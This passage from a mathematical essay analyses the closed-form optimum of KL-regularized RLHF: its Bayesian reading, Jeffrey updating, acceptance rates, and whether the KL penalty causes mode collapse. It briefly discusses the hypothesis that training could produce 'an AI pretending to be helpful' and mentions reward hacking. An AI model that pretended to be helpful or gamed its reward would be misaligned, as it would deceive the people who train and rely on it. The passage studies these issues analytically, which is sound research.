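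No such event exists if the reward is unbounded, even when π* does. In the earlier example where the reward equals the text's length, Z is finite at β = 2, but multiplying exp(n/2) by a positive constant can't keep it below one for every length n. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls the likelihood reading "informal" for rewards with unbounded distributions, such as Gaussians. Fan uses a more careful name for π* in general, a Gibbs posterior. A Gibbs posterior results from a generalized Bayes update, which replaces the likelihood with an exponentiated score that need not be the probability of anything.

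Even when the reward is bounded, the likelihood is only formal unless O is something that could be true or false of the output. The inoffensiveness example meets this condition at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the weight becomes the tenth power of the probability, as if ten independent judges all had to find the text inoffensive. A text with a probability of 0.9 then gets a weight of 0.35, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.001. Reward models trained on pairwise preferences do not meet the condition, for a different reason. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that people prefer y to y′, and odds, unlike probabilities, can exceed one.

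In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence follows from a model of how the data arose. Here the developer sets it through β, which Fan says controls how concentrated the posterior is. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, although the evidence had not changed.

In principle, a verifier's known error rate could determine β. Suppose that the verifier's verdict is all that anyone knows about an answer, and that 98% of the answers it accepts and 2% of the answers it rejects are correct. Conditioning on correctness then weights accepted answers 49 times as heavily as rejected ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, this gives β = 1/ln 49, or about 0.26. At β = 0.001, a value that Brantley and colleagues used in training, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, and no real verifier is that reliable. A developer may have good practical reasons to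 use such a small β, but the Bayesian interpretation doesn't justify it.

Taking the likelihood literally also has the awkward consequence of favoring responses with uncertain rewards over responses with certain rewards of the same average. Hahami and colleagues average the likelihood over the possible rewards, as Bayes' rule requires, and obtain an effective reward of β·log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average reward. If a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its effective reward at β = 0.1 is 0.93, so the posterior strongly favors it over a response whose reward is certainly 0.5. A developer worried about errors in the reward model would usually prefer the certain response. Hahami and colleagues obtain that preference by assuming an adversary who can shift the reward's distribution subject to a KL penalty, which lowers the uncertain response's effective reward to 0.07.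 This rule comes from robust optimization and does not follow from the Bayesian reading alone.

### Adding rewards and reusing them

Adding two rewards multiplies their weights, because exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) equals exp(r₁/β)·exp(r₂/β). Bayesian updating likewise multiplies the likelihoods of two pieces of evidence if they are independent given the output. A developer could also apply the rewards one after the other, using the optimum for r₁ as the reference for r₂. The result is the optimum for r₁ + r₂, whichever reward comes first.

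Multiplying the weights is inappropriate when the rewards share their errors. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons provide largely the same evidence, so adding their rewards counts much of it twice.

The extreme case is to use one reward twice. If π* from the first round becomes the reference for a second round with the same r and β, the new optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(r(y)/β) = π_ref(y)·exp(2r(y)/β).

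If the optimum becomes the reference for a second round with the same reward and β, the new optimum is the one for the original reference at β/2. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45 in the first round and to 0.86 in the second, which is the same probability that one round at β = 0.25 would give. More generally, the values of 1/β add up across rounds. A developer who keeps replacing the reference with the latest optimum therefore applies a weaker penalty relative to the original model with each round, even though β never changes.

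A Bayesian would reject the second update because the evidence is the same as before. A commenter on the essay by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, has a similar worry about ordinary training, suspecting that typical KL penalties are too weak to match Bayesian updating, as if the model had seen each example 50 times. In the formula, counting the evidence 50 times is equivalent to dividing β by 50. Whether a given β overcounts the evidence depends on how strong that evidence is, which nobody has measured for most rewards.

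### Jeffrey updating with a 0-or-1 reward

By the odds rule, a 0-or-1 reward leaves the proportions among accepted outputs, and among rejected ones, as they were. The optimum changes only the total probability of "accepted":

π*(y) = q·π_ref(y | accepted) + (1 − q)·π_ref(y | rejected),

where q is the new probability of acceptance, which depends on β.

This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It covers cases where experience makes a proposition more likely without making it certain, such as looking at a cloth by candlelight to judge its color. Ordinary conditioning is the special case q = 1.

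Suppose the reference produces two correct proofs with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.63 and 0.27. At β = 0.5, the correct proofs rise to 0.27 and 0.18, and the wrong ones fall to 0.38 and 0.16. The ratios within each group are still 3 to 2 for the correct proofs and 7 to 3 for the wrong ones, so the verifier doesn't affect which correct proof is more likely.

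As β approaches zero, q approaches 1 and the update becomes ordinary conditioning. Dymetman calls the resulting distribution the filtered model. For rewards with more than two values, *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives that the optimum keeps the reference's proportions within each reward level. The optimum is then a Jeffrey update over the levels.

A fixed β sets the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise, not the final probability q, so updates on two verifiers give the same result in either order. If a developer instead tuned each round to reach a set acceptance rate, such as 90%, the second round could move the first verifier's rate away from its target, and the order could matter.

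### Objections to the reading

Scientists usually apply Bayes' rule to hypotheses about the world, whereas π* is a distribution over outputs. Fan describes the more familiar kind of posterior, in which a model uses several examples of a task to update its probabilities for which task it faces. More examples normally sharpen that posterior, but collecting more samples for a fixed prompt, reward and β does not change π*. A high reward also makes a false sentence more probable without providing any evidence that it is true.

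One can reply that an update on outputs implies an update on whatever produced them. Suppose that the reference is a mixture of hidden sources h, such as different kinds of author. Summing π* over outputs gives each source a new probability proportional to

p(h)·E[exp(r(y)/β) | h].

Sources whose texts tend to earn high rewards gain probability. This is an inference about who would have written an accepted text, so it is a real posterior when O is a real event. It is not evidence about whether the rewarded claims are true.

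Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis that RLHF turns a pretrained model into a conditional version of itself, and they ask which condition it would represent. Training for helpfulness might yield "this is a very helpful AI" or, equally, "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Under this formula, if both sources produce acceptable answers 90% of the time, a 0-or-1 reward does not change the pretrained odds between them. If a careless source succeeds 30% of the time, its odds against either of them fall by up to two-thirds.

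π* is unique, but this difficulty remains because the formula fixes only the output distribution for each prompt on which the reward is defined. Two networks can agree on all the training prompts and differ elsewhere. A trained network also doesn't have to work by conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often lose variety in a way they shouldn't if they had reached π*, and take this as a sign that the models may depart from π* in other ways too.

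Hubinger and colleagues also discuss which rewards have a clear meaning. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the camera frame, and 0 otherwise, corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. This is exact only in the limit of small β with the penalty in place, because reward maximization alone permits any mixture of cat pictures. A rating of how beautiful an image looks is harder to interpret, because the model might learn to produce beauty or only what that rater finds beautiful. Where possible, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Otherwise, they suggest a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. By the odds rule, rewards between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is too large to be a practical limit when β is very small.

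Another objection comes from decision theory, where a posterior describes what to believe and a separate step chooses the best action. Sampling an action from the posterior would often be a mistake, since a user may want only the best output. If variety has value, a critic can say that the developer should include it in the reward. The Bayesian reading doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the reference distribution is worth preserving.

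Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their account. It offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and it doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

The closed form goes some way toward explaining the regularity. Suppose that rewards under the reference follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by σ²/β, and the KL divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

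gain in expected reward = σ·√(2·KL(π*‖π_ref)).

For other distributions, the same relation holds approximately when the update is small. However, it describes the optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training. The relation applies to those policies only if training stays close to the optima.

The calculation also helps a little with choosing β. To reach a divergence of K nats, a developer would set β near σ/√(2K), which is 0.29 for 6 nats when σ is 1. The predicted gain is then about 3.5 standard deviations, which fewer than one in 3,000 reference samples would reach. Few reward models have been checked that far into the tail, and the Gaussian assumption may well fail there.

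## What the optimum becomes when many outputs share the top reward

A mathematics problem may have thousands of correct write-ups, and a 0-or-1 verifier gives them all the same reward, whether clumsy or elegant. By the odds rule, the odds between any two of them stay at their reference value for every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that lowering β therefore never makes an unlikely correct answer more probable relative to a likely one.

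A small β also doesn't favor outputs that pass the check by a wide margin over outputs that barely pass. If a program has to finish within two seconds, one that takes 1.9 seconds and one that takes a millisecond both get a reward of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts by mistake also get a reward of 1, so their probabilities relative to those of correct answers don't change either.

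### The acceptance rate and its cost

Let A be the reference's acceptance rate, the total probability that π_ref gives to accepted outputs. In the closed form, the accepted outputs have a combined weight of A·e^(1/β) and the rejected ones a combined weight of 1 − A. The acceptance rate of π* is therefore

q = A·e^(1/β)/(1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

Dymetman gives this formula, and Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) derive it independently in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. The probability of a wrong answer, 1 − q, stays above zero at every positive β, so *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) calls correctness only a "soft preference". This probability depends on the problem as well as on β. At β = 0.1, it is 0.4% for a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time and about 98% for one that the reference solves once in a million attempts.

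Since the proportions within each group do not change, the penalty depends only on A and q:

KL(π*‖π_ref) = q·log(q/A) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − A)).

This is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and A. As q approaches 1, it rises toward but never exceeds −log A. Near-perfect accuracy thus requires at most 0.69 nats of divergence on a problem that the reference solves half the time, and at most 6.9 nats on one that it solves once in a thousand attempts.

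Dymetman illustrates the case with five outputs, whose reference probabilities are (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The verifier accepts the first three, so A is 0.5. The formulas give:

| β | Acceptance rate | π* | Penalty, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | (0.15, 0.32, 0.26, 0.13, 0.13) | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | (0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.33 |
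| 0.2 | 0.993 | (0.199, 0.437, 0.358, 0.003, 0.003) | 0.65 |
| Toward 0 | Toward 1 | Toward (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) | Toward 0.69 |

The second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first in every row. The probability of the most likely accepted output does not approach 1, however small β becomes.

Solving the first formula for β gives the value that produces a chosen acceptance rate:

β = 1/(log(q/(1 − q)) + log((1 − A)/A)).

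For a target acceptance rate of 90%, β has to be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, so the policy stays at the reference. Dymetman argues that developers should specify the acceptance rate they want and work out β from it, since the same β gives different acceptance rates for different base models.

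The same argument applies to the prompts within one training run. At β = 0.5, the optimum raises acceptance from 0.5 to 0.88 on one prompt, but only from 0.001 to 0.007 on a harder one. A developer who wanted the same acceptance rate on both would need a separate β and an estimate of A for each prompt. Estimating A takes far more samples on hard problems than on easy ones, because a success rate of 0.001 is hard to distinguish from zero.

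### The filtered model as the limit

The last row of the table is the filtered model, written π_f from here on. It gives each accepted output probability π_ref(y)/A and each rejected output probability zero.

Among all policies that produce only accepted outputs, π_f is the closest to the reference. The proof takes one line. On accepted outputs π_ref(y) equals A·π_f(y), so for any fully accepted policy π,

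KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_f) − log A.

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the first is zero only when π is the filtered model π_f. So π_f always answers correctly and otherwise changes the base model as little as possible. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason to train toward π_f directly.

To see that π* approaches π_f, divide the numerator and denominator of the closed form by e^(1/β). An accepted output then has probability

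π*(y) = π_ref(y)/(A + (1 − A)·e^(−1/β)),

and a rejected one has probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

As β falls to zero, e^(−1/β) vanishes and e^(1/β) grows without limit. The first expression tends to π_ref(y)/A and the second to zero, which are the probabilities under π_f.

Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved this limit and a stronger version in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. That distance is 1 − q, the probability of a rejected output. Dymetman adds that the forward KL, KL(π_f‖π*), also goes to zero. It equals −log q, which in the five-output example is 0.13 nats at β = 0.5 and about 0.00005 nats at β = 0.1.

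By contrast, the reverse KL, KL(π*‖π_f), is infinite at every positive β, because π* always gives some probability to rejected outputs and π_f gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives them some probability, so if it were trained by minimizing KL(π‖π_f), the loss would be infinite for every policy, and π_f is therefore usable in this direction only as a limit.

The optimum also jumps at β = 0, where all fully accepted policies tie, so a run without the penalty does not solve a limiting case of the penalized problem. Kruszewski and colleagues say that nothing protects diversity at β = 0. This is true of the objective, but a training run may still preserve some variety by starting from the reference and moving slowly.

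The filtered model has less variety than the reference in this example because two of the five outputs are gone. The entropy falls from 1.57 nats to 1.05, which is like going from about 4.8 equally likely outputs to 2.9. *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) gives a general lower bound on the entropy of π*, which is the average of the reference's entropies within the accepted and rejected groups, weighted by q and 1 − q. A fall in entropy after training is therefore weak evidence that correct solutions have disappeared, and one has to measure the variety among correct answers separately.

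### What still acts on a policy when every output is accepted

Suppose that training reaches a policy whose outputs all pass the verifier. Its expected reward is 1 and cannot rise further. Substituting the identity above into the objective gives

J(π) = 1 + β·log A − β·KL(π‖π_f).

Only the last term still depends on the policy. It pulls the proportions among accepted outputs back toward the reference's, with a strength proportional to β. Nothing in the objective pushes the policy toward shorter, stranger or more extreme accepted outputs. Matrenok and colleagues note that if the reference is always right on some prompt, the optimum on that prompt is the reference unchanged.

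Similarly, in GRPO training, the reward gives no gradient when all the answers in a group are correct, because each answer's reward equals the group's average. At 99% accuracy with groups of eight, this happens in about 92% of groups. Zhang points out that an added KL term still gives a gradient in such groups. Without that term, these groups contribute nothing, so nothing restores proportions that earlier steps have distorted.

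We can also use the identity to measure the distortion. A policy whose outputs are all accepted needs a penalty of only −log A. Any excess equals KL(π‖π_f), the drift that did not increase the reward. If a model always solves a problem that its reference solved half the time, and the measured penalty is 5 nats, then about 4.3 nats are unnecessary. For a policy with acceptance rate q below 1, the necessary part is the two-coin formula given earlier.

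At the small values of β common in practice, the objective favors the reference's proportions only very weakly. In the five-output example, a policy that always produces the second output is 0.82 nats from π_f, which lowers the objective by 0.08 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0008 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, that policy scores higher than one that has the reference's proportions but errs once in a thousand samples.

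Dymetman makes the same point with two imperfect policies. One keeps the reference's proportions among accepted outputs and has an acceptance rate of 93%. The other puts 88% of its probability on the third output alone and has an acceptance rate of 98%. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.78 nats larger, so it has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064. An unrestricted policy would improve on both, but the ranking matters when the model cannot represent π*, as in Dymetman's experiment with a deliberately restricted model.

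If two policies produce only top-reward outputs, the gap between their values of KL(π‖π*) stays constant as β falls, and the gap in the objective is β times that constant. At β = 0.001, the formula for π* still gives the exact proportions of these outputs, but a training algorithm that follows noisy estimates of the objective gets very little signal about them.

The pull also depends on what the penalty uses as its reference. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Zhang's method does a version of this, with an anchor built from a frozen copy of the model, and so do the "reference resets" in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Both works derive the rule given in the earlier section on reusing a reward, that k rounds are equivalent to one round at β/k if each reaches its optimum. With a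 0-or-1 reward, many such rounds lead to the filtered model of the original reference.

The derivation assumes that each round ends exactly at its optimum. If a round ends with distorted proportions instead, the next reference contains the distortion, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to it. The second paper also reports that resets reached a significantly higher true reward than a lower β did, even though both have the same optimum, so the trained policy evidently depends on how it was trained as well as on the optimum.

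### How exact the tie has to be

The results above assume that accepted outputs have exactly equal rewards. Suppose that in the five-output example the first output earns 1.1 instead of 1. Its weight relative to the other accepted outputs then grows by a factor of e^(0.1/β):

| β | Factor | First output's share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
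| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.9998 |

At β = 1 the bonus barely changes the probabilities, and at β = 0.01 the other two correct answers have almost no probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. A reward difference of 0.1 then makes one of two otherwise equal outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

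Reward differences affect the optimum through their ratio to β, so rewards are effectively equal only when their differences are much smaller than β. To change the odds between two outputs by less than 10%, a difference must be smaller than about 0.095β, which is roughly 0.01 at β = 0.1 and 0.0001 at β = 0.001.

The limit as β approaches 0 changes as well. Dymetman shows that for any bounded reward whose maximum some output attains, π* tends to the reference conditioned on the outputs with that maximum. With the bonus, only the first output has the maximum reward, so the limit is a point mass on it, and the largest possible penalty rises from 0.69 nats to ln 10, or 2.30. A bonus of 0.0001 leads to the same point mass. The size of the bonus affects only how small β must be before the first output has more than half the probability, which happens below β = 0.072 for the larger bonus and below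 β = 0.00007 for the smaller.

Many rewards that look tied differ slightly. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.0001 per token to discourage rambling, and one correct answer is 300 tokens longer than another. The 0.03 difference in reward multiplies the shorter answer's odds against the longer one by 1.35 at β = 0.1 and by about 10¹³ at β = 0.001. Randomness in the verifier can have a similar effect, because the objective contains the average reward. If a test suite times out on 1% of the runs of a correct but slow program, its average reward is 0.99. At β = 0.001, its odds against a faster program that always passes fall by a factor of 22,000.

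GX-Chen and colleagues solve the odds rule for the β at which a higher reward exactly offsets a lower reference probability:

β = (difference in reward)/(difference in log reference probability).

In a simulation, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two groups become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched from favoring the first group to favoring the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Groups with exactly equal rewards have no such crossing point because the difference in reward is zero.

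### Rewards that keep rising

A reward with no plateau gives a very different optimum. Suppose outputs vary in some quality s, such as enthusiasm, and s is Gaussian under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the reward is s itself, the Gaussian formulas given earlier apply. As β falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the mean of s rises from 2 to 10, far beyond anything the reference is likely to produce, and the KL divergence from the reference grows from 2 to 50 nats.

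Now suppose that a checker gives a reward of 1 to every output with s of at least 1, and 0 to the rest. About 16% of the reference's outputs pass. However small β becomes, the optimum's mean s stays below 1.53, its penalty stays below about 1.84 nats, and fewer than 1% of its outputs have an s above 3. This is because enthusiasm beyond the threshold adds no reward, and extreme enthusiasm is rare under the reference.

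Capping the first reward at 1, so that it rises with s and then stays level, leads to the same limit as the checker. Squashing it with a logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), does not, because a higher s always earns slightly more even though the reward stays below 1. At β = 0.1, the most likely value of s under the optimum is about 1.5. At β = 0.001, it is about 5.2, which the reference would exceed only about once in ten million samples. The optimum can therefore keep moving toward extremes as β falls, even when the reward has an upper limit and looks flat on a graph.

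### Rare correct solutions stay rare

A mode, such as one way of solving a problem, usually contains many outputs that differ in wording. Its probability under π* is the sum of the probabilities of those outputs. If they all share the top reward, this sum approaches the mode's total reference probability divided by A as β approaches 0.

The most common kind of answer may not include the most likely single text. Suppose the reference model produces one geometric proof with probability 0.02 and each of 10,000 wordings of an algebraic proof with probability 0.00001. The geometric proof is 2,000 times as likely as any one algebraic wording, but the algebraic wordings have a total probability of 0.10. If these are the only correct answers, five-sixths of the filtered model's outputs are algebraic.

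The same arithmetic keeps an uncommon method uncommon. If the reference solves a problem by a standard method 29.7% of the time and by an unusual one 0.3% of the time, the filtered model uses the unusual method in 1% of its answers, which is still an increase in absolute terms. The optimum never lowers the probability of an accepted output and can raise it by a factor of at most 1/A.

On a training prompt with a correct verifier, π* therefore has a pass@k at least as high as the reference's for every k. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning lowered pass@k at large k, sometimes below the base model's. The exact optimum cannot explain a drop below the base model on training prompts. The cause must be how training departs from π* or how the model generalizes to other prompts.

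GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction about proportions by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a task that asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored.

They present collapse as a natural result of solving the objective correctly, which would be true for a reference that almost never produces one of the numbers. But the formula only preserves an imbalance already in the reference. If 70% of the reference's valid answers were 1, then 70% of the optimum's would be too. A run that ended on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, because the optimum would have kept the base model's bias toward 1. The experiment therefore shows a stronger effect than the closed form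 predicts.

Reversing the penalty to β·KL(π_ref‖π) does not help rare answers either. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum, which is then β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the acceptance rate is 0.81 instead of 0.88, and the accepted outputs still have shares of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 of the accepted probability.

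A more surprising case is a reward for pass@k itself. Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimum has the usual form, with β replaced on each prompt by

β/(k·(1 − q)^(k − 1)),

where q is the optimum's own acceptance rate. The denominator is the rate at which pass@k improves as q rises. It is small when most samples already succeed, so easy prompts get a stronger effective penalty. At β = 0.5 and k = 4, acceptance in the five-output example is 0.61 instead of 0.88. On a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time, it is 0.24 instead of 0.07.

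Rewarding pass@k thus shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones. Within any one problem, correct solutions keep the same proportions as in the reference model, since the new β is the same for all of them. A developer who wants a rare method to become common has to give it a higher reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a reward whose optimum gives all accepted outputs equal probability. They take the accepted output with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor, and give every accepted output y a bonus of β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which cancels the differences in reference probability. In the five-output example at β = 0.1, this takes bonuses of only 0.079 for the first output and 0.020 for the third. On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this reward learned to produce both about equally often.

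Making every correct answer equally likely is a questionable goal when the outputs are long. A correct solution in garbled prose would become as likely as a clear one, and there are far more ways to write badly than well. The proposed algorithm reduces this problem by picking its anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it can reward only texts that the policy already produces. But its exact optimum discards the reference's information about which correct answers are well written, and preserving that information was one reason for the penalty.

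## What "mode-seeking" means here, and whether it causes the loss of diversity

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and argues that this usual penalty therefore tends to make a model's output less diverse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats this explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the reverse KL as favoring a few high-reward responses and the forward KL as covering all plausible ones.

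The KL penalty can't favor high-reward responses, because KL(π‖π_ref) does not contain the reward. If all rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference policy, with every mode intact. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which models trained with this penalty lost diversity, but the same training also maximized a reward, so the loss alone does not show that the penalty caused it.

### Two reverse KLs

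The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is part of the objective and, together with the reward and β, determines the optimum π*. The divergence from the optimum, KL(π‖π*), appears when the objective is rewritten, and it measures how far a policy falls short of π*. Both are reverse KLs because the trained policy is their first argument, but Korbak and colleagues warn that they are different quantities.

In the earlier example with a wrong answer at probability 0.9 and a right answer at 0.1, training at β = 0.1 starts with a penalty of 0 and a divergence from the optimum of 6.70 nats. At the optimum, the penalty is 2.30 nats and the divergence is 0. Successful training therefore increases the reverse KL from the reference policy while reducing the reverse KL from the optimum.

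The shape of the target π* and the divergence that training minimizes are easy to confuse because they are linked when a developer trains on the penalized objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that the regularizer determines both. Mode-seeking concerns the divergence, and therefore how the model is fitted to π*.

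### When reverse KL seeks modes

The textbook claim that reverse KL is mode-seeking comes from variational inference, where a simple distribution approximates a complicated one. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at −4 and 4, and the approximation must be a single bell curve. The forward KL is lowest when the approximation has the target's mean and variance, which gives a broad curve centered at 0, where the target has almost no probability. The reverse KL of this broad curve is about 2.1 nats, while that of a curve matching one hump is only 0.69. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore gives a curve that covers only one hump.

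The same thing can happen with three outputs. Let the target be (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and suppose that only two policies are available:

| Policy | Reverse KL, KL(π‖target) | Forward KL, KL(target‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The concentrated policy has the lower reverse KL, and the even policy has the lower forward KL. Most of the concentrated policy's forward KL comes from the second output, which has probability 0.49 under the target and 0.01 under the policy. The even policy's reverse KL is high because it produces the third output a third of the time, about 17 times as often as the target does.

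However, reverse KL does not generally favor concentrated policies. If the target is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), the reverse KL is 0.65 for the concentrated policy and 0.46 for the even one, so minimizing it now selects the even one. Reverse KL heavily penalizes placing probability where the target has very little.

If the policy (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) is also available, minimizing either divergence selects it, because both are zero there. The two divergences are also nearly equal for policies close to the target, such as (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), where each is about 0.0002 nats. The direction of the KL makes a large difference only when the best available fit is poor. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting two kinds of distribution to a two-humped target. A Gaussian shows the familiar mode-seeking and mass-covering behavior, but a distribution with a separate probability for each outcome reproduces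 both humps under either KL.

A policy that can be any distribution also can't get stuck in a local minimum of KL(π‖π*), because this divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities. Wang and colleagues mention a similar condition when they say that other divergences can lead to different solutions, especially when the model is "under-specified". A real network can't represent every distribution and isn't perfectly trained, so mode-seeking may still contribute to the loss of diversity in practice, but it can't make π* itself less diverse.

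### Collapse by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity comes from the target, π*. Maximizing the penalized objective means matching π*, as proved earlier, so if π* has little variety, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would produce a policy with little variety. They then use the odds rule to show two ways π* can lack variety.

A small β turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability. If correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference's preference for one over another at every β. They conclude on their project page that diversity is lost because of the objective, not because of a quirk of training.

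The argument is strong when rewards are unequal, and raising β doesn't fully solve the problem. In one simulation where all outputs had the same reference probability, the policy collapsed onto the highest-reward output at small β. At larger β, it covered more of the good outputs but also produced more bad ones.

This trade-off can be severe. Suppose there are two good outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and 1,000 bad ones with a reward of 0, all equally likely under the reference. β must be at least 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.144, to keep the better output no more than twice as likely as the other good one. At that minimum, each bad output is 1,024 times less likely than the best one, but together the bad outputs still have 39% of the optimum's probability. No value of β here gives both near-perfect quality and a balanced choice between the two good outputs.

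Equal rewards support a weaker conclusion, because the optimum only preserves an imbalance already in the reference. In the introduction to the paper's earlier version, GX-Chen and colleagues restrict the claim to correct answers with vastly different reference probabilities. The published abstract lists equal verifiable rewards as a cause of concentration without that condition.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse and that the KL penalty opposes it. This agrees with the closed form when rewards are unequal, since a larger β moves the optimum back toward the reference's spread. If the penalty were causing the loss of diversity, a larger β would make it worse. When correct answers have exactly equal rewards, the expected reward is the same however a policy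 divides its probability among them, so any pressure toward collapse must come from the training procedure.

### Different standards of diversity

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty explains how fine-tuning keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model, which is nearly the opposite of what GX-Chen and colleagues claim. Both papers use the same formula for π*, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as diverse.

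GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability. They describe this definition as informal, and it can't be met literally when there are many good outputs, since 10,000 equally likely outputs have a probability of only 0.0001 each. In practice, their standard is that similarly good outputs should be about equally likely. Korbak and colleagues instead ask whether the trained model keeps the original model's distributional properties. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a much weaker standard, since its proof that regularization avoids mode collapse shows only that every output has a nonzero probability.

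In the earlier example of a common and a rare method, whether diversity has been lost depends on the standard used. At β = 0.1, the optimum uses the common method in 99% of its answers and the rare one in 1%, so it has nearly collapsed if the standard is even coverage. If the standard is the reference's own balance between the two methods, nothing has changed, because the odds were already 99 to 1. If the standard is non-zero probability, no diversity has been lost either, since even wrong answers remain possible.

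The claim of Korbak and colleagues can fail by their own standard when rewards are unequal. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 turns an original 50–50 split into one where the higher-reward output has almost all the probability, despite the KL penalty. Their claim therefore holds only if reward differences are small relative to β.

A standard that only requires non-zero probability is too weak to be useful. In its experiments, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a KL weight of 0.01 and an entropy bonus with the same weight. The effective β is their sum, 0.02, so a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two outputs by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

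*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another standard, under which each outcome's probability should be proportional to its reward. Its method divides each outcome's reward r by the outcome's probability p under the policy. The average of r/p over the policy's own samples is the sum of all the rewards, which doesn't depend on the policy. However, if each update treats 1/p as a fixed weight, the average update follows the gradient of Σ r·log p, which is highest when p is proportional to r. With a 0-or-1 reward, this again means equal probability for every accepted outcome.

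The appropriate standard depends on what the reference's proportions mean. In ordinary writing, they reflect which phrasings are natural, so a developer has good reason to keep them. In drug discovery, one of the applications GX-Chen and colleagues test, a molecule that the reference rarely generates may be just as valuable as one it generates often, so it makes more sense to cover both evenly.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

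If the direction of the penalty were the cause of lost diversity, reversing it should help. The objective would then be

J_fwd(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π_ref‖π).

Only two terms in this objective depend on the policy, Σ π(y)·r(y) and β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y). GX-Chen and colleagues maximize their sum with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the calculus proof for the ordinary penalty. At the maximum, every output that the reference can produce satisfies

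r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ,

where the constant Λ is the same for all outputs. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)).

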